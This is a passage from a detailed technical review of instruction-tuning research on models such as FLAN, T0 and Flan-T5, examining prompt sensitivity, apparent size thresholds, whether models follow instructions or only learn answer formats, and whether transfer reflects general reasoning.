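A model tuned on one style of prompt can also look weak when tested on another. Sutawika and colleagues found that mTk-Instruct, a multilingual relative of Tk-Instruct, did much worse than an mT0 of the same size on naturally worded prompts. They attribute this to its training on prompts with fixed fields for the definition, input and output. Such a mismatch is unlikely to have hurt FLAN, because Wei and colleagues wrote both its training and its test prompts.

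Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training to discourage memorisation, may be an overlooked difference between the studies. Wang and colleagues found that it substantially improved zero-shot scores after tuning for every architecture and objective they tried. T0 used a dropout rate of 0.1, but Wei and colleagues do not mention dropout when describing FLAN's tuning. If they left it out, FLAN's smaller models may have overfitted to the training tasks, though nobody has tested this on those models.

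### How much did the untuned models have to lose?

In the size experiment, Wei and colleagues probably tested the untuned models with GPT-3's prompts, as they did for their main results, whereas T5+LM had the same prompts as T0.

This choice favours FLAN's untuned models. OpenAI had adjusted the GPT-3 prompts by hand to get the best performance. Wang and colleagues found that on each dataset the GPT-3 prompt beat the average T0 prompt and was usually about as good as the best T0 prompt. The difference was largest for untuned decoder-only models, the type FLAN used as baselines.

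T0's untuned baseline, by contrast, averaged only 1.5 points above chance on T0's tests. Its average had so little room to fall that the tests could hardly have revealed the kind of harm that Wei and colleagues observed. Sutawika and colleagues' tests have the same limitation, because the untuned BLOOM also averaged close to chance. Sutawika and colleagues attribute BLOOM's low average to zero-shot testing with prompts that nobody had selected for performance.

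T0's gain doesn't depend entirely on a weak baseline. On Wang and colleagues' second set of tests, which used GPT-3-style prompts for both models, T5+LM scored 39.0 and T0 scored 52.2. This 13.2-point gain is smaller than the 19.3 points on T0's own tests, but still large. The second set covered only the 11-billion-parameter models and included some datasets that T0's own tests didn't, three of them from T0's training data.

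Tuning can visibly harm performance when the untuned model can already do the task. BLOOM's results on HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, are an example. The figures are the percentage of problems solved on the first attempt.

| BLOOM model | Untuned | Tuned | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 560M | 0.8 | 2.2 | +1.4 |
| 3B | 6.5 | 6.3 | −0.2 |
| 7.1B | 7.7 | 8.1 | +0.3 |
| 176B | 15.5 | 12.1 | −3.5 |

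Here tuning helped the smallest model and hurt the largest, the reverse of FLAN's pattern. Sutawika and colleagues blame the short answers in the training data. On the same problems, the 176-billion-parameter model wrote an average of 247 characters before tuning and 144 after. As tuning continued, scores on classification tasks kept rising, but scores on translation and summarisation jumped at first and then fell. FLAN's held-out average included open questions as well as multiple-choice tests, so a similar shift towards shorter answers could have lowered it.

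A stronger baseline does not fully explain the different results. Wang and colleagues' small decoder improved with tuning even when GPT-3-style prompts were used, and Wei and colleagues' larger models improved even though their untuned versions presumably had the same advantage. Size did make a difference in FLAN's own experiment, but it may not make the same difference with other training data or tests.

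### Are size thresholds real?

Wei and colleagues concluded that the benefits of instruction tuning "emerge only with sufficient model scale". Researchers call an ability emergent if small models show no sign of it and performance then rises sharply beyond some size. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) argue that the apparent threshold depends heavily on how much the models have been trained on the kind of task in the test.

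They call such practice training on the test task. A model that trains on other multiple-choice exams before being tested on MMLU has trained on the test task, even if every MMLU question is new to it. Training on the test questions themselves is different, and would be cheating. Developers began to mention practices like adding instruction data to pretraining in reports from late 2023 onwards.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems. They estimated each model's pretraining computation *C* as six times its number of parameters times its number of training tokens. They then fitted the accuracy *A* to

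*A* = α · max(0, log *C* − *c*) + θ · *New* + *r* + ε

where *r* is the chance level, *c* is the point at which accuracy starts to rise, and α is the slope after that point. *New* is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the average advantage of newer models at equal computation. The last term, ε, is random error.

Suppose that *r* is 25, α is 15, and *c* is 22, using base-10 logarithms. An older model pretrained with 10²² operations would score 25, the chance level, and one pretrained with 10²³ would score 40. If θ were 7, a newer model pretrained with 10²³ operations would score 47.

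Newer models had a fitted advantage of about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then finetuned all 56 models on the same data and tested them again. For MMLU they used about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice datasets, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics examples. Older models improved much more than newer ones, and the remaining difference between the groups was small and not statistically significant.

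Newer models differ from older ones in many ways, so this result alone does not prove that practice caused the gap. To test this, the researchers recreated the gap by finetuning copies of older models and leaving the originals unchanged. The copies outperformed the originals by a margin similar to that of newer models over older ones. Finetuning both groups then removed the advantage. Accuracy still rose with pretraining computation afterwards, so the extra training did not make all models equally good.

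Changing the format of the questions had a similar effect. On ARC and HellaSwag, newer models had no significant advantage when the researchers scored each answer by its probability as a continuation, but they did much better when the researchers listed the options and asked the model to pick one, as in MMLU. Scoring MMLU answers as continuations removed the newer models' advantage there. Newer models therefore seem to do better on MMLU largely because they are better at multiple-choice questions, and much less because they know more for the same computation.

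The threshold also fell. Among the older models, MMLU accuracy began to rise at about 10²² operations, roughly the computation used to pretrain the 6.9-billion-parameter version of Pythia, an open model. After finetuning on 64,000 examples, it began to rise at about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, roughly the computation used to pretrain the 410-million-parameter version. A straight line relating accuracy to the logarithm of computation then explained 95% of the variation, up from 63%.

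This weakens the case that the ability appears at a fixed model size. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues still found a sharp rise on MMLU with the Brier score, a continuous measure that uses the model's probabilities, although some earlier researchers had attributed emergence to all-or-nothing measures such as accuracy. More practice shifted the threshold even when the measure stayed the same.

The T5 models show the same pattern. Untuned models from 80 million to 11 billion parameters score between 25.1 and 26.7 on MMLU, and the smallest model has the highest score. After tuning on the Flan data, the scores rise steadily with size, from 28.7 to 52.6.

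In FLAN, instruction tuning changed from harmful to beneficial somewhere between 8 billion and 68 billion parameters. This result comes from one pretrained model family, one training mixture and one set of tests, so it does not establish a minimum size for instruction tuning. Tuning also improved the 8-billion-parameter PaLM and the smaller BLOOM models, which shows that any threshold must depend on more than parameter count.

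The account by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues covers only part of the FLAN result, which they did not test directly. Wei and colleagues deliberately kept the tested kind of task out of training, whereas Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave models practice with it. Their equation can describe a small model that stays at chance until it has enough practice, but not one that gets worse after tuning.

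None of these studies retrained FLAN's small models, and Google did not release the FLAN models publicly. A direct test would be to tune separate copies of one open decoder-only model family, at several sizes, on FLAN's seven clusters and on T0's training data. Researchers would need to test every model before and after tuning, with both GPT-3-style prompts and plain instructions. They would also need to report results for each dataset separately, to distinguish a general loss of ability from a loss on a few tasks that the untuned model could already do.

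## Do the models follow the instructions or learn the form of the answers?

The models do both, and the balance depends on the model and the amount of tuning. After minimal tuning, nearly all of a small model's gain on classification can come from learning to write one of the permitted answers. Larger models and longer tuning also bring improvement at the tasks themselves. But T0 and T0++ still score well above chance on a task when the instruction asks for something else, which suggests that they often recognise the task from the input and make little use of the instruction.

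### What each explanation predicts

A prompt might contain two sentences and, as its instruction, the question "Does the second follow from the first?" A model that answers correctly may have used the question, or it may have learned in tuning that prompts of this form call for "yes" or "no" and chosen between them without using the question. Researchers can distinguish these explanations by changing only the instruction.

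| Change to the prompt | If the model uses the instruction | If it has learned only the form of the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the instruction | The score falls | Little change, as long as the permitted answers are clear |
| Keep only the list of permitted answers | The score falls | No change |
| Ask a different question | The answers fit the new question | No change |
| Ask for a wrong answer | The model gives a wrong answer | The model gives its usual answer |

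A model that had learned only the form of the answers would do no better than guessing, and T0 beats guessing on most of its held-out tests. But it could beat guessing without following the instructions if the input makes the task recognisable. For example, a model with some skill at comparing sentences can score well on NLI under almost any instruction, because two sentences and a choice of "yes" or "no" already look like NLI.

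### Training without instructions

Wei and colleagues checked whether FLAN needed instructions or whether training on many tasks was enough. They trained one version on inputs and outputs alone, so a translation example had the input "The dog runs." and the output "Le chien court." For another version, they put the task and dataset names before each input, as in "[Translation: WMT'14 to French]". They tested both on four held-out kinds of task, and gave the first version FLAN's ordinary instructions in the test because the inputs alone would not have specified the task.

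| Training prompt | Test prompt | NLI | Reading comprehension | Closed-book questions | Translation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions (FLAN) | Instructions | 56.2 | 77.4 | 56.6 | 30.7 | 55.2 |
| Bare inputs | Instructions | 50.5 | 58.2 | 25.5 | 15.0 | 37.3 |
| Dataset names | Instructions | 52.8 | 63.0 | 44.8 | 25.9 | 46.6 |
| Dataset names | Dataset names | 60.2 | 64.9 | 40.8 | 21.9 | 47.0 |

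Training with instructions beat training on bare inputs by 18 points. That gap exaggerates the value of instructions, because the tuning data for the model trained on bare inputs contained none. The last row gives a fairer comparison because its training and test prompts have the same style. Training with instructions still scored 8 points higher on average, and almost 16 points higher on closed-book questions. A tag such as "Translation" also briefly describes the task, so even this version included some instruction.

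NLI is the exception, with dataset names beating instructions by four points. That whole lead comes from CB, a very small dataset. On the other four NLI datasets, the two versions average 54.3 and 54.2. Instructions therefore added nothing over dataset names on NLI, the task that later critics tested most.

The experiment also can't show which part of an instruction helped. A question such as "Does the premise entail the hypothesis?" describes the task and makes clear that the answer is "yes" or "no", so removing the question removes both kinds of information.

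Some of FLAN's individual outputs are hard to explain by answer form alone. When asked, it put a sentence into the past tense or the passive, and it replaced the subject and verb with ones named in the prompt. The base model, before tuning, had responded to a request to translate "The dog runs" into French with "The dog runs after the cat". But FLAN failed to return the second word of a sentence, and when a prompt asked for an answer in Danish, it translated the question instead. These examples are hand-picked, so they show what FLAN could do but not how often.

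### Misleading and irrelevant instructions

Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, varied the instructions given to an unmodified T0, which had not been trained on any NLI data. They wrote all their NLI templates, more than 30 in five categories, before the evaluation so that they could not pick the ones that suited their argument. They used rank classification with "yes" and "no", so the model always gave a permitted answer.

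The table averages their zero-shot scores on RTE within each category. Guessing would score 50%, and answering "yes" every time would score 52.7%.

| Category | Example of the text added to the two sentences | T0 3B | T0 11B | T0++ 11B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proper instruction (10 templates) | Are we justified in saying that …? | 65.7 | 75.7 | 82.4 |
| Moderately misleading (5) | Can that be paraphrased as …? | 65.3 | 71.0 | 73.1 |
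| Extremely misleading (5) | Is this a sports news? | 64.8 | 61.4 | 63.5 |
| Irrelevant (5) | Single-family zoning is bad for American cities. | 60.5 | 63.1 | 57.7 |
| No added text (2) | – | 62.3 | 63.9 | 62.3 |

For the 3-billion-parameter T0, a proper instruction was worth less than a point more than an extremely misleading one. The advantage was 14 points for the 11-billion-parameter T0 and 19 for T0++, which has the same size but trained on more datasets. T0++ was also the only model whose scores with proper instructions differed significantly from those in all four other categories. (The paper lists identical scores for T0 3B and T0++ with no added text, so one pair may be a copying error.)

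The meaning of the instruction therefore matters more in a larger model with broader training. But some misleading prompts produced much higher scores than the model would have got by following them. RTE's sentences are all grammatical, so a model that answered "Is this grammatically correct?" would say "yes" every time and score 52.7%. T0++ scored 77.6% with this prompt, about the same as with "Are we justified in saying that …?" It scored 72.2% when the only added text was a complaint about inflections in Middle English.

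The paraphrase question is an even better test, because T0++ had trained on three paraphrase datasets and should have been able to answer it. A strict paraphrase detector would do no better than chance on RTE, but T0++ scored 76.2% with this question. It seems to have compared the sentences in much the same loose way whichever question the prompt contained.

However, a model that followed the instructions would also get some of these low scores. The correct answer to "Is this French?" is "no" for every item, and always answering "no" would score 47.3%. T0++ scored 48.4%, so it may well have answered the question as written, while the 3-billion-parameter T0 scored 56.7%. A category average therefore mixes prompts that T0++ may have followed literally with others that it clearly did not.

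Webson and Pavlick ran a similar zero-shot test on WSC, the older coreference dataset, with misleading prompts such as asking whether a pronoun "married" the person it might refer to. Proper and misleading prompts both averaged about 62%. This is weaker evidence that T0 ignores instructions than it seems, because five of the eight misleading prompts scored exactly 63.46%, as would happen if T0 gave the same answer to every item. If that answer was "no", T0 may have been following the prompt, since "no" is a sensible answer to an absurd question about marriage.

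### Answer words and punctuation

Webson and Pavlick also trained the models on a few labelled RTE examples before testing them. After 16 examples, the median score of the 11-billion-parameter T0 was 79.4% with proper instructions and 79.1% with irrelevant ones. Labelled examples can reveal the task by themselves, so it is less surprising that the instruction stopped mattering.

The choice of answer words had a much larger effect. Webson and Pavlick gave the 3-billion-parameter T0 a sensible NLI question but made the correct answer "cat" for entailment and "dog" otherwise. The model learned this far more slowly than it learned NLI from the misleading question "Does the paragraph start with 'the'?" with the usual "yes" and "no". Even "agree" and "disagree" worked much worse than "yes" and "no". This is some of the most direct evidence that the form of the answers can matter more than the meaning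 of the instruction, although it concerns how fast a model learns from examples rather than its zero-shot performance.

Punctuation also affected the results. The irrelevant templates put the second sentence in quotation marks, followed by a question mark. When Webson and Pavlick removed these marks, the small T0's scores dropped substantially, but removing them from proper instructions made no significant difference. The punctuation had evidently made the irrelevant prompts look somewhat like questions.

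### What people do with the same prompts

The argument from bad prompts assumes that people would do badly with them. Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* and found that it held for misleading instructions but not for irrelevant ones. People reliably ignored irrelevant instructions and, like the models, did well at the underlying task. When the instructions were deliberately misleading, people followed them and the models did not.

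T0's good scores after a remark about zoning are therefore poor evidence that it processes prompts differently from people. Its scores with misleading questions are still a problem for the claim that it follows instructions as people do, because a person asked "Is this grammatically correct?" answers that question.

T0's scores differ systematically between instruction categories. Webson and Pavlick considered whether it ignores all instructions, but that alone can't explain these differences. T0's training data suggests another explanation. Most of its templates kept the dataset's original task, so the wordings for a given record usually called for the same judgement. A model could learn to answer most of them by recognising the kind of input, and the training loss wouldn't penalise it for using the instruction only as a weak hint.

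### Definitions reduced to a list of labels

Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, altered the instructions during training as well as in the test. They tuned the 770-million-parameter T5+LM on 756 tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions and tested it on 119 held-out tasks. One version had the full task definitions and another had simplified ones. For example, one full definition describes a task in which the model reads a short story with two possible middles and answers "1" or "2" to pick the one that makes the story incoherent. The simplified definition is "Label: 1. Label: 2." For tasks with no fixed labels, such as writing a question, the simplified version had no definition.

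Models trained and tested on simplified definitions scored almost as well as those trained and tested on full ones. This held for classification and for written answers, with between 10 and 800 training examples per task. Kung and Peng agree with earlier studies that removing definitions entirely lowers scores, but they attribute the drop to the loss of the labels.

Full definitions had a small advantage when the researchers gave credit for partly correct answers, but part of that advantage had little to do with understanding. In one task, 94% of the correct answers contained the word "REFERENCE", which appears eight times in the full definition. The model with full definitions wrote that word in 55% of its answers and the other model in 4%, but neither got any of those answers completely right.

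The main comparison has a serious weakness because every prompt also contained two solved examples, from which a model can often work out the task without a definition. In the theoretical analysis in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (Tong, Zeng and Zhang, 2026), each new solved example adds evidence about the task, while a single shared instruction counts only once.

Kung and Peng also tested the examples. They kept the full definition but put one example in the training prompts whose answer had the right format but was wrong. This barely lowered scores with up to 50 training examples per task, and lowered them slightly with 200. But a wrong example in the test prompt lowered the score of every version, mostly on word analogies such as "soda : can. water : ?", so the tuned models did use the content of their prompts. In both experiments, the models could still rely on whichever part of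 the prompt the researchers had left intact.

A smaller check with T0 avoids this problem, since T0's prompts contain no solved examples. Kung and Peng retrained the 3-billion-parameter T0 with only the labels as a prompt for classification tasks and no prompt for tasks with written answers. It scored 60.7 overall, against 61.9 with T0's full prompts. At this size, the wording of the task seems to have added about a point beyond the list of labels.

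This is compatible with FLAN's large losses. FLAN's bare inputs lacked the labels as well as the task description, and its tests included translation and open questions. T0's held-out tests are nearly all short multiple-choice tasks, which a model can often recognise from the input and labels. FLAN was also a far larger model.

### How much of the gain is guessing?

To find out how well a model could score by knowing only the answer format, Kung and Peng compared the tuned models with random guessing among each task's valid labels. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the expected label exactly. The table also includes their results with constrained decoding, which, like rank classification, allows only valid labels as answers.

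| Model | Answers that are valid labels | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| T5+LM 770M, untuned | 27% | 12.8% |
| Same model, tuned on 1 example per task | 97% | 43% |
| Random guessing | 100% | 42.6% |
| Same model, tuned on 10 examples per task | 96.2% | 44.3% |
| The same, with constrained decoding | 100% | 47.1% |
| Same model, tuned on 200 examples per task | – | 52% |
| T0 | 64.6% | 34.0% |
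| T0, with constrained decoding | 100% | 51.3% |

Tuning on one example per task more than tripled the score, but only to the level of guessing. The score rose because the model gave valid labels far more often, though those labels were no more accurate than before. About 47% of the untuned model's valid labels were correct, compared with about 44% of the tuned model's.

With 200 examples per task, the model beat guessing by about nine points, so longer tuning taught it something beyond the format. But it scored about 39 points higher than the untuned model, and guessing could account for 30 of them.

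T0's result points the other way. Its 34.0% is below guessing, which on its face suggests that it had learned nothing useful for these tasks. The actual trouble was that more than a third of its answers were not valid labels. Constrained decoding raised it to 51.3%, almost nine points above guessing and above the small model tuned on this very collection. T0 had skill at the tasks that its answer format had concealed. (Its overall score matches the published one for the 11-billion-parameter T0, so it was probably much larger than the model it beat.)

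Answer format can inflate or hide the measured gain from instruction tuning, depending on how researchers score the output. It inflates the gain most when the untuned model writes freely and invalid answers count as wrong, as in the tests of Tk-Instruct. T0's held-out tests used rank classification, so answer format can't inflate its gain there in this way.

### Do the findings extend beyond small models and classification?

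Kung and Peng acknowledge that they tested no model above 7 billion parameters. Size seems to matter, since the effect of a proper instruction in Webson and Pavlick's tests was much larger at 11 billion parameters than at 3 billion. However, when Kung and Peng repeated their experiment on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, the result was close to the one at 770 million. With one solved example in the prompt, LLaMA scored 59.2% on classification with full definitions and 56.6% with simplified ones. The gap on written tasks was similar, at three points.

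The type of instruction data may matter as much as size. When Kung and Peng simplified the task definitions, Alpaca, a version of the same LLaMA model trained on 52,000 varied instructions, lost 3.4 points on classification but 9.6 points on written tasks (from 44.4 to 34.8) without further tuning. Alpaca evidently used the definitions when it had to write an answer. Further tuning on Super-NaturalInstructions reduced the loss on written tasks to three points, perhaps because each task in that collection has a single definition and many records, so the model can learn to recognise the task without the definition.

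In classification tasks, a list of labels narrows down what the task could be, and guessing from the list often succeeds. Open requests have no such list, which supports the complaint that the critical studies rely too heavily on classification. However, T0 and Flan-T5 were trained mostly on tasks with short answers, so the studies' criticism applies to the kind of task these models were built for.

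Kung and Peng also suggest that pretrained models may already understand instructions to some degree, though their experiments did not examine this. If so, tuning on labels alone might be enough to bring out that ability. This can't explain their main result, however, because the models tuned with simplified definitions weren't given full instructions in the test either. The suggestion is more plausible for recent models, whose pretraining often includes instruction data.

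### Instructions that conflict with a familiar task

Misleading NLI prompts are a weak test of instruction following because the misleading question and the right one often have the same answer. Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, used instructions for which a model that complies always gives a different answer from one that does the usual task. They asked models for an incorrect option in a multiple-choice question, the opposite of a text's sentiment, or twice the answer to an arithmetic problem. They tested five sizes of Qwen3.5, a recent model family trained far more than T0.

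For each item, let *y* be the normal correct answer, *ŷ*ₛ the model's answer to the standard instruction and *ŷ*ₙ its answer to the conflicting one. The failure rate is

*P*(*ŷ*ₙ = *y* | *ŷ*ₛ = *y*)

The failure rate counts only questions that the model can solve. If a model solves 160 of 200 questions normally, and still gives the correct option for 120 of those 160 when the prompt asks for an incorrect one, its failure rate is 75%. If unsolved questions were included, a weak model would seem to follow the instruction whenever it got one wrong by accident.

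The table gives failure rates averaged over three wordings of each instruction. RACE-Middle contains reading questions from school exams, ARC-Challenge contains science questions, Rotten Tomatoes contains film reviews, and MultiArith contains arithmetic problems.

| Parameters | Normal accuracy on RACE-Middle | Failures, RACE-Middle | Failures, ARC-Challenge | Failures, Rotten Tomatoes | Failures, MultiArith |
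|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 70.2% | 95.7% | 79.8% | 93.6% | 60.7% |
| 2 billion | 81.1% | 98.0% | 92.1% | 84.1% | 21.5% |
| 4 billion | 90.6% | 80.7% | 36.1% | 36.8% | 19.9% |
| 9 billion | 92.8% | 25.1% | 20.1% | 49.9% | 5.2% |
| 27 billion | 95.0% | 4.2% | 0.5% | 8.6% | 17.7% |

The smallest models nearly always gave the normal answer on RACE-Middle. Random choice among the four options would have produced this failure only 25% of the time, so the models were doing the familiar task rather than guessing. At 27 billion parameters, the failure had almost disappeared on the multiple-choice tests, even though normal accuracy on RACE-Middle rose by only 25 points across the whole range of model sizes.

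The trend is less regular elsewhere. On MultiArith, the largest model failed more often than the one with 9 billion parameters. The smallest model's failure rate there means little because the model solved only about 16 of the 180 problems. Wording also made a large difference at middle sizes. On sentences from financial news, the 9-billion-parameter model's failure rate averaged 57% across the three wordings, with a standard deviation of 47 points. It must have followed at least one wording most of the time and usually failed with another.

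Some of the failures may reflect limited ability rather than ignoring the instruction. To reverse a sentiment, a model has to identify it and then invert it, but Farajidizaji and Raina switched off the models' reasoning mode and took the answer from the first token. A small model might do better if it could write down the true sentiment first. Limited ability is a weaker explanation for the failures on multiple-choice questions, where any of three wrong options would have satisfied the instruction.

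These results make it more plausible that the 770-million-parameter T5 and the 3-billion-parameter T0 were too small to use instructions reliably. They don't establish a size threshold for T0 or Flan-T5, because all five models came from one family and were trained differently from both.

### Training examples that do not need their instruction

If a model can predict the right answer without the instruction, training on that example does little to teach it to use instructions. Kadasi, Upperwal and Singh (2026), in *Task-Specificity Score*, turned this idea into a measurement. For an input *x*, an instruction *i* and a target *y*, another model writes *K* alternative instructions that someone might plausibly give for the same input, without access to the target. The score is

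*TSS* = log *p*(*y* | *i*, *x*) − log [(1/*K*) Σₖ *p*(*y* | *i*ₖ, *x*)]

If the target has a probability of 0.4 under the true instruction and averages 0.1 under the alternatives, the score is log 4, or about 1.39. The score is zero if the target also averages 0.4 under the alternatives, because the instruction then does not help predict the answer. A short label such as "yes" could easily get a low score, because it would be a reasonable reply to many questions.

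Kadasi and colleagues used this score, and a refined version that also rewards fluent answers, to select training data from three instruction datasets, including part of Super-NaturalInstructions. They trained three models of about a billion parameters or less. When they kept only 5% of the data, the best selection method beat random selection in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset. The average gain was 0.7 points on the sum of four benchmark scores, or less than 0.2 points per benchmark.

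That record is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers compared seven methods, including random selection, and reported the best one after testing. If all seven were equally good, random selection would still be best in only one or two of the nine cases. Methods based on the score won all eight of the other cases, which is more encouraging. With 15% of the data, however, these methods won only five of the nine cases. Random selection won two, and methods that ignore the alternative instructions won the other two.

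The largest gain came from Llama 3.2 with 45% of the Alpaca data, where selecting examples by the refined score beat random selection by 6.1 points in total and improved results on all four benchmarks. But those benchmarks measure knowledge and commonsense. The study did not test whether a model trained on instruction-dependent examples would stop answering "Is this grammatically correct?" as if it were a question about entailment.

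## Is the transfer evidence of general reasoning?

The transfer is weak evidence of general reasoning. Instruction tuning improved T0 and Flan-T5 on some new problems that require inference, and neither guessing nor recall explains all of that improvement. But T0 stayed close to chance on syllogisms, Flan-T5 usually did no better when it wrote out its steps, and some of the largest changes in Flan-T5's reasoning scores probably come from the form of its answers. Whether a model reasons is also separate from whether it follows instructions, since a model that treats every pair of sentences as an entailment problem, whatever the instruction, may still be reasoning about the sentences.

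### What general reasoning would predict

Reasoning here means combining several pieces of information to reach a conclusion that isn't given in any one of them. For example, a model might be told that a red book is to the left of a green one and a blue book is to the right of the green one, and then have to work out which book is leftmost. The question is whether instruction tuning gave the models a way of solving such problems that works across subjects.

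If the transfer reflects general reasoning, a tuned model should improve on new puzzles that take several steps. It should do about as well when a puzzle about books is rewritten to be about birds on a branch, or when the clues are absurd, such as a mouse outweighing a horse. The gain should also remain after researchers rule out that the model recalled the answers or merely gave valid answers more often.

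Webson and colleagues did not claim that T0's transfer was evidence of general reasoning. They wrote that the leading hypothesis at the time was that models learn to understand prompts as task instructions, but that other researchers had challenged it. They chose to "remain agnostic as to why prompts support generalization", and claimed only that prompts are a natural format for multitask training and that this training works on held-out tasks.

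### T0 on 14 BIG-bench tasks

T0's eleven main test sets contain few problems that take several steps to solve. The 14 BIG-bench tasks are more demanding, and some are logic puzzles. The benchmark's maintainers supplied only one prompt for each task, so the scores don't measure how much T0 depends on the prompt's wording.

| Task | What the model has to do | T5+LM | T0 | Gain | T0++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
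| Conceptual | Interpret combinations of concepts | 25.0 | 62.5 | 37.5 | 75.0 |
| Vitamin C | Check a claim against a short quotation | 38.3 | 64.7 | 26.4 | 70.0 |
| Logical deduction | Work out the order of objects from clues | 31.0 | 55.4 | 24.4 | 43.6 |
| Code description | Match a program to a description in English | 18.3 | 36.7 | 18.3 | 58.3 |
| Known unknowns | Tell whether a question has a known answer | 52.2 | 63.0 | 10.9 | 52.2 |
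| Logic grid | Solve a logic grid puzzle | 31.0 | 39.6 | 8.6 | 39.4 |
| Novel concepts | Find what several things have in common | 9.4 | 15.6 | 6.2 | 28.1 |
| Hindu knowledge | Answer questions about Hindu mythology | 32.0 | 36.0 | 4.0 | 40.0 |
| Language ID | Name the language of a sentence | 16.7 | 20.7 | 4.0 | 22.2 |
| Movie dialog | Tell whether two lines have the same speaker | 50.2 | 53.8 | 3.6 | 54.0 |
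| Syllogisms | Judge whether an argument is valid | 50.0 | 51.8 | 1.8 | 50.3 |
| Winowhy | Judge the reason for a coreference answer | 45.8 | 47.4 | 1.6 | 48.2 |
| Misconceptions | Tell true statements from common errors | 51.6 | 52.5 | 0.9 | 54.8 |
| StrategyQA | Answer yes/no questions with unstated steps | 52.3 | 52.7 | 0.5 | 54.4 |

T0 beat T5+LM on every task, by 10.6 points on average, but four tasks accounted for 72% of the total gain. The largest gain was on the conceptual task, which may have had only 16 questions. All the published scores for that task fit a test of that size, and T5+LM would then have answered four questions correctly and T0 ten. Vitamin C is NLI in another form, with the quotation as the premise and the claim as the hypothesis. T0's gain there extends its success on RTE and CB to fact-checking, but it isn't evidence of a new skill.

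T0 hardly improved on StrategyQA and syllogisms, the two tasks that most directly require several steps of reasoning. StrategyQA includes questions like whether Aristotle used a laptop. To answer, a model has to know when he lived and when laptops appeared, and then compare the dates. StrategyQA was also the only task where no version of T0 beat all of Google's baseline models. Missing facts may explain that result, but they can't explain the result on syllogisms, which contain everything needed to judge them. T0 scored 51.8% on syllogisms, where guessing would give 50%.

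Logical deduction is the best evidence that T0 learned general reasoning. The score rose from 31.0 to 55.4, and the task resembles nothing in T0's list of training tasks. But the score fell to 44.2 in T0+ and 43.6 in T0++, which were trained on more datasets. The published scores are consistent with a test of 500 puzzles, which would give a standard error of about 2.2 points, so the choice of puzzles is unlikely to explain a drop of almost 12 points. More question-answering data should not damage a general method for ordering objects, though it could easily change how a model responds to a particular prompt. Random variation between training runs could also explain the drop.

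The average over all 14 tasks rose from 46.6 for T0 to 49.3 for T0++, largely because of gains on code descriptions, novel concepts and the conceptual task. Scores on all three kinds of logic puzzle fell, though by less than two points on syllogisms and logic grids. Broader training therefore helped T0 most on tasks other than formal inference.

### What happens when Flan-T5 writes out its steps?

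If Flan-T5 learned to reason in writing from its chain-of-thought examples, its answers should improve when it writes out its steps first. Longpre and colleagues tested this with 3-billion-parameter models on BBH. The scores below are from prompts that included solved examples.

| Training data | Direct answers | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Full Flan 2022 | 39.3 | 35.2 |
| Without chain-of-thought data | 30.0 | 12.0 |
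| Without added input inversion | 24.2 | 13.0 |
| Without mixture balancing | 24.3 | 15.4 |
| Without few-shot templates | 30.8 | 23.3 |
| P3 only | 30.8 | 26.1 |

Written reasoning lowered the score in every row. Retraining the model without the chain-of-thought data cut its score with written reasoning from 35.2 to 12.0, but it scored 30.0 with direct answers. It could therefore still correctly answer many of the questions it missed when it had to write out its reasoning, so the drop is not clear evidence that the chain-of-thought data had taught the model to reason.

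The other rows also count against that reading. Leaving out the added inverted tasks cut the score to 13.0, although the ordinary chain-of-thought examples stayed in training. The model tuned only on P3 scored 26.1 without any of the chain-of-thought data that Flan 2022 added. More probably, the chain-of-thought examples taught the model a layout in which it explains first and then gives an answer that the scoring program can recognise. A model needs that layout to benefit from written reasoning, but learning it does not improve the reasoning.

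Without solved examples in the prompt, written reasoning appeared to help, as Flan-T5 scored 26.2 with direct answers and 33.9 with chain of thought. This too may be an effect of answer format. *The CoT Collection* (Kim, Joo and colleagues, 2023) tested Flan-T5 at the same size, also without examples, but used rank classification for most tasks. Direct answers then scored higher than written reasoning, at 37.1 against 34.1, although the two teams' versions of BBH also differed slightly.

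Kim and colleagues also noticed that Flan-T5 often wrote no explanation, even after the prompt "Let's think step by step". They had to force it to produce at least eight tokens before its answer.

### Training on more explanations

Flan-T5 may have had too few explanations to learn from, since only nine of its training datasets included them. Kim and colleagues produced 1.84 million more, covering 1,060 tasks from the Flan collection, and trained Flan-T5 further on them to create CoT-T5. Codex, an OpenAI model, wrote the new explanations after receiving both the question and the correct answer, so they are justifications of known answers rather than records of solving the problem.

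The next table gives zero-shot BBH scores.

| Model | Direct answers | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| T5+LM 3B, untuned | 27.0 | 26.7 |
| T0 3B | 27.5 | 26.6 |
| Flan-T5 3B | 37.1 | 34.1 |
| CoT-T5 3B | 36.2 | 38.4 |
| T0 11B | 33.6 | 31.8 |
| Flan-T5 11B | 41.0 | 38.6 |
| CoT-T5 11B | 42.6 | 42.2 |

At 3 billion parameters, T0 scored about the same as the untuned model on BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), so the skill that let it pick sensible story endings did not carry over. Training on the extra explanations raised Flan-T5's chain-of-thought score by 4.3 points at 3 billion parameters and 3.6 at 11 billion. The paper reports a gain of 2.6 for the larger model because it averages the gains with and without written reasoning. After this training, the smaller model scored higher with written reasoning than without it, but the larger one still did as well without it.

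Explanations helped more on T0's own eleven held-out datasets. When Kim and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter T0 on explanations for 163 of its training tasks, its average score rose by 8.65 points.

Individual BBH tasks show how uneven the effect was at 11 billion parameters.

| Task | Chance | Flan-T5, direct | Flan-T5, chain of thought | CoT-T5, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
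| Tracking 3 shuffled objects | 33 | 24.4 | 28.8 | 41.8 |
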